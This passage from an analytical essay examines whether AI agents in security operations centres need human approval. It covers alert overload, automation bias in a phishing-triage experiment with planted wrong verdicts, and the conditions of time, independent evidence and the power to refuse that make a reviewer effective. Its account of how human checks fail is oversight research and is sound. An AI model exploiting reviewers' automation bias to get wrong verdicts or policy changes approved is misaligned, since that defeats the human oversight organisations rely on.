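Even the average of 29 minutes leaves little time for a human decision. Analysts in the university SOC needed 8 to 20 minutes for an ordinary ticket, so even if the alert arrives as soon as the attacker gets in, an analyst has to start on it within 9 to 21 minutes. An unfamiliar ticket can take an hour, and by then the average attacker has already moved on from the point of entry. A few slow intrusions probably raise the average, so more than half of attackers may be faster than 29 minutes.

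The 241-day head start matches an IBM figure that *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert triage, gives as the time to identify *and* contain a breach. Waiting for approval can explain very little of it, since even if every response waited a full day for approval, that would account for only 0.4% of the total. Autonomy would shorten the 241 days mainly by finding intruders sooner, for example by investigating alerts that nobody reads now.

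### More alerts than analysts

Many security alerts seem to go uninvestigated. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which organisations never investigated 55% of their alerts, and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every one. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security specialists, who reported almost 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unhandled. Both companies sell products for this problem, and the figures are respondents' estimates, not counts from logs.

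The scale is still plausible. Reviewing 3,000 alerts a day at 8 minutes each would take 400 hours, or 50 full-time analysts. At 20 minutes each, it would take 125 analysts. Without a verdict from software, most of these alerts would realistically get none. This is the best argument for autonomous triage, but it applies less well to policy changes because there are far fewer of them.

### What people add

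The arguments for keeping people involved are that software lacks some relevant knowledge, as with the student tunnels in the university SOC, and can't be held accountable for its decisions. People can also question the goal itself, which no amount of training on the Kitware reward would have taught the software to do.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* adds that analysts can imagine what an attacker might try and recognise threats unlike anything in the training data. The survey concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Tsegai and colleagues also present their triage system as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

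Trent (2026), in *Don’t Anoint the Agents*, argues that an organisation can delegate a task to software but remains accountable for the result. Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, is "extremely skeptical" of sales pitches for autonomous defence and warns against confusing automation with safety. Durbin heads the Information Security Forum, which offers research and advice to its member companies.

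Closing alerts quickly can also hide weak evidence. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) argues that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts, using the 2023 breach of the phone-software company 3CX as an example. The malicious code arrived inside the company's own signed application, so a rule that trusted valid signatures would have dismissed alerts about it. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells tools for analysing suspicious files.

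Many on both sides accept a similar division of labour between software and people. According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), security leaders at the conference wanted software to handle reversible, high-volume tasks, and people to approve anything that could disrupt operations or cause irreversible damage. Antipov would let software investigate by itself but would put stricter limits on its power to block systems, remove employees' access or close a case. Aubley's exception for high-value systems is close to this.

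A few people distinguish between acting under a policy and changing it. In KBKast (2026), Sean Duca, who co-founded and runs the security company getsoteria.ai, argues that software should act by itself only inside a boundary that it can't set or cross. ASIS's *The Authority Gap* proposes that people audit the rules that govern AI agents instead of auditing individual transactions. Neither offers evidence that people are good at auditing rules.

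### Analysts told that an email is safe

Antipov writes that analysts who got a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without advice. The claim probably comes from a Microsoft experiment on its own product. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the ratio as 2.7.

Bono hired 167 outside security analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI agent's verdict beside each email and could read its explanation. The third knew nothing about the agent but received the emails in the order it had chosen, with those it judged malicious first.

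The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to add mistakes. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the explanation the agent had written for a real Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80% of the "malicious" ones and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct. Everyone earned more for working quickly and accurately, and correctly identifying an attack counted four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless email.

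| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Saw the verdict | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, correct | Analyst catches the attack | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious, correct | Analyst clears the email | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analyst raises a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, wrong | Analyst misses the attack | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first and third rows could easily be due to chance. Each analyst saw only one email of the type behind the 46% and 17% figures, so these represent about 26 of 56 analysts and about 9 of 52. The samples are too small to estimate the ratio precisely, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 experiments.

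The advice did reduce false alarms. Analysts without it flagged more than a third of the harmless emails, about four more each than analysts who saw the verdicts. Both groups caught about four of the five attacks in their queues. The advice therefore didn't make analysts worse overall, but it made them much less likely to find the attacks the agent had missed, and finding those is the main reason for having analysts check.

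Contrary to the usual conclusion, Bono recommends that analysts not review emails the agent judges "not malicious", since they tend to agree with that verdict anyway. Microsoft's product already closes these emails automatically. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared, and automatic closing would miss all of those attacks. If the agent finds 80% of attacks, the team catches about 70% with automatic closing, after analysts' own mistakes. Reviewing every email would raise that to about 81%, cutting the number of missed attacks by more than a third.

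The extra review takes a moderate amount of time. Analysts spent about two minutes on each harmless email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) In the experiment, they would have needed a little over an hour of rechecking to find one extra attack. If 12% of emails were malicious, as in Microsoft's own sample, it would take about two hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful phishing email would do to the organisation.

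Bono reports no statistically significant difference in recall between automatic closing and unaided analysts, and infers that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. However, with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a drop in recall of several percentage points. The paper's main figures, 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute and a 77% improvement in accuracy, also assume an agent that makes no mistakes. Bono writes that 80% accuracy is close to what Microsoft measures for the agent on large samples, and at that level the figures drop to 5 times and 48%.

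A SOC could instead hide the verdict from whoever rechecks the email. The unaided group caught 83% of the attacks that the agent supposedly missed. If 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is wrong, a team whose analysts catch errors as often as Bono's did would need about 5,550 random checks to be 95% sure of finding an error when analysts can see the verdict, and about 3,610 when they can't.

### How far automation bias reaches

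Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice from software or miss problems the software didn't flag. The strength of this bias varies a great deal between experiments.

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a threshold that matters for the diagnosis. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

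In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public identified objects in images and then saw a machine's advice. They followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. Both they and cadets at the US Military Academy rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. A distrustful reviewer can also harm security by refusing a policy change that would have stopped an attack.

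These percentages are much smaller than Bono's, but they count different things. The 7% includes assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, whereas the 46% covers only cases in which it was wrong. People in both image studies also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while Bono's analysts saw the verdict from the start. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they decide first. According to the same paper, explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

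The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. Approving a change to a security policy usually takes one click, while rejecting it may require a written reason or a better proposal. A team could make both take the same effort.

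Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks where workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Bono's result is a reason not to rely on that pattern, because it came from professional analysts doing familiar work for pay that depended partly on accuracy.

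### Analysts working with AI

A study of analysts at work is more reassuring. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts in the university SOC distrusted the AI assistant's reports until screenshots let them see each lookup. The analysts read the reports, changed verdicts they disagreed with and caught some invented details. But the assistant was unofficial and analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues expect this made them careful, and don't know how management's approval would affect analysts' trust in the tool.

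In an Australian study, CSIRO similarly reports that analysts used ChatGPT-4 to interpret alerts, analyse code and polish reports, but made the judgement calls themselves. An analyst who asks what a command does still has to decide whether it is an attack. A tool that starts with a verdict removes that step, so the good habits in these two SOCs may not carry over to such tools.

In another study, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that analysts using Dropzone AI's alert investigation tool finished investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. Virtualization Review (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with the tool and 86% without it in one scenario, and 85% and 81% in the other. Those are relative improvements of 13% and 5%, so the 22–29% figure must measure something else. The gain in speed is the firmer result, and it would cut a 20-minute ticket to 8–11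 minutes, well under the average breakout time.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025) comes closest to pairing people with a defence trained by reinforcement learning. Its game takes place on an attack graph, a map of a cloud system's weaknesses that gives the probability of getting from one to the next. An attacker trained by deep Q-learning moves through the graph while the defender chooses which weakness to protect.

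The learned defender predicts the attacker's next move on the assumption that the attacker goes for the best immediate gain, then picks the best reply. In simulations, it protected more data than a defender trained by ordinary Q-learning. People then played the defender, some with information about rewards and others with the learned defender's estimates of where the attacker would go next. Those who saw the estimates anticipated the attacker better and protected more data.

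Aref and colleagues recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk and describe them as IT security experts, but a short paid game can't reproduce the workload or stakes of a security operations centre. The game also rewarded participants for trusting the software, because the software's predictions suited the attacker in the game.

The players' mistakes may be more relevant to oversight than their scores. They tended to avoid a choice that had just failed and repeat one that had just worked, even though a single outcome is weak evidence about a choice when luck plays a part. A manager with the same habit might withdraw a good policy after one missed intrusion or keep a bad one after a quiet month.

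### Adoption and trust

SOCs are adopting AI faster than they are deciding how to supervise it. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Kelly reports that 39% of respondents to Dropzone's survey had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. A sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), reports that 91% of practitioners plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

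In a survey by the research firm Omdia that Rapid7 published, 92% of respondents said AI enhances analysts instead of replacing them, but 41% worried about over-reliance. Companies that sell security software published or paid for much of this material, and none of the figures measures how often analysts accept a wrong verdict.

Adopting AI may also affect who can supervise it later. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a study by the automation company Swimlane in which AI reduced repetitive work but some staff feared for their careers. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, warned at Black Hat that companies replacing entry-level staff with AI lose the chance to train their successors. Analysts learn what normal activity looks like on their network by triaging alerts. If software takes over that work, the organisation may eventually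 have nobody who can tell whether a new triage rule is sensible.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

A person in the loop makes a system safer only if that person has time to think, information that doesn't come from the software's own reasoning, and the power to refuse. Approving a policy change meets these conditions differently from approving a single action:

| Condition | Single action | Policy change |
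| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Minutes at most during a fast attack | Usually hours, except in an emergency |
| Independent information | Logs and lookups about one event | Replays and trials, often using the same model or records as the change |
| Power to refuse | The suspect machine keeps running | The old policy stays in force, if the supplier allows it |

Reviewers can keep up with policy changes more easily than with individual actions, as the earlier comparison of review hours showed, unless the changes arrive faster than people can read them. A half-hour review of a single action takes longer than the average breakout time.

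TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* suggests using separate AI models to check the work and pick out what needs human attention. The separation seems to matter, since Tsegai and colleagues found that a model reviewing an investigation within the same context could introduce new errors instead of correcting the old ones. Their own system gave the reviewer a fresh context. People would still have to sample the changes that such a filter lets through, because they would not otherwise see them.

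Reviewers can usually get independent information more easily for a single action than for a policy change. An analyst deciding whether to isolate a server can look up the address it contacted, and the answer doesn't depend on the software that raised the alarm. For a policy change, the reviewer has to judge hundreds of future decisions from simulations and replays that may share the proposal's faults.

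An explanation written by the software is not independent evidence either. In Bono's study, the false explanations were taken from other emails and only sounded right, but nearly half of the analysts who received one missed the attack. The screenshots in the university SOC were more useful because they showed the source itself. For a new rule, the equivalent would be the raw records of some alerts it would treat differently, including some the reviewer picks at random. The reviewer should also be told which records are missing because, as Antipov points out, a lack of suspicious connections proves nothing if the network log never arrived.

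Refusing an action during an attack can be harmful because the attacker may still be on the machine. Refusing a policy change normally leaves the organisation's existing defence in place, so a reviewer with doubts can more easily say no. This is less true when the change responds to a new attack or corrects an outdated model.

Sometimes an organisation has no such power, as CrowdStrike's customers discovered in 2024. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do so within an hour, about twice the average breakout time.

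Even all three conditions may not be enough. Bono's analysts could inspect the same evidence as the unaided group and were free to disagree with the agent. Both groups felt some pressure to work quickly, but seeing the agent's verdict led Bono's analysts to miss far more of the same attacks than the unaided group did.

Reviewers of policy changes could therefore judge a sample of the affected cases before learning how the old and new rules would treat them. Researchers do not appear to have tested this, or to have measured how often people approve a harmful security policy. The expert at Sola Security was clearly not rubber-stamping, but nobody independently checked the accepted links.

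An organisation could test its own reviewers as Bono tested analysts, by planting changes it knows are harmful and stopping them before release. The sample would be small, so a reviewer who caught all 20 planted changes could still have a miss rate of up to 14%, by the same calculation as for REFINE's perfect scores. But if the reviewer approved nine of the 20, the organisation would learn that its approval step offers much less protection than it had assumed.
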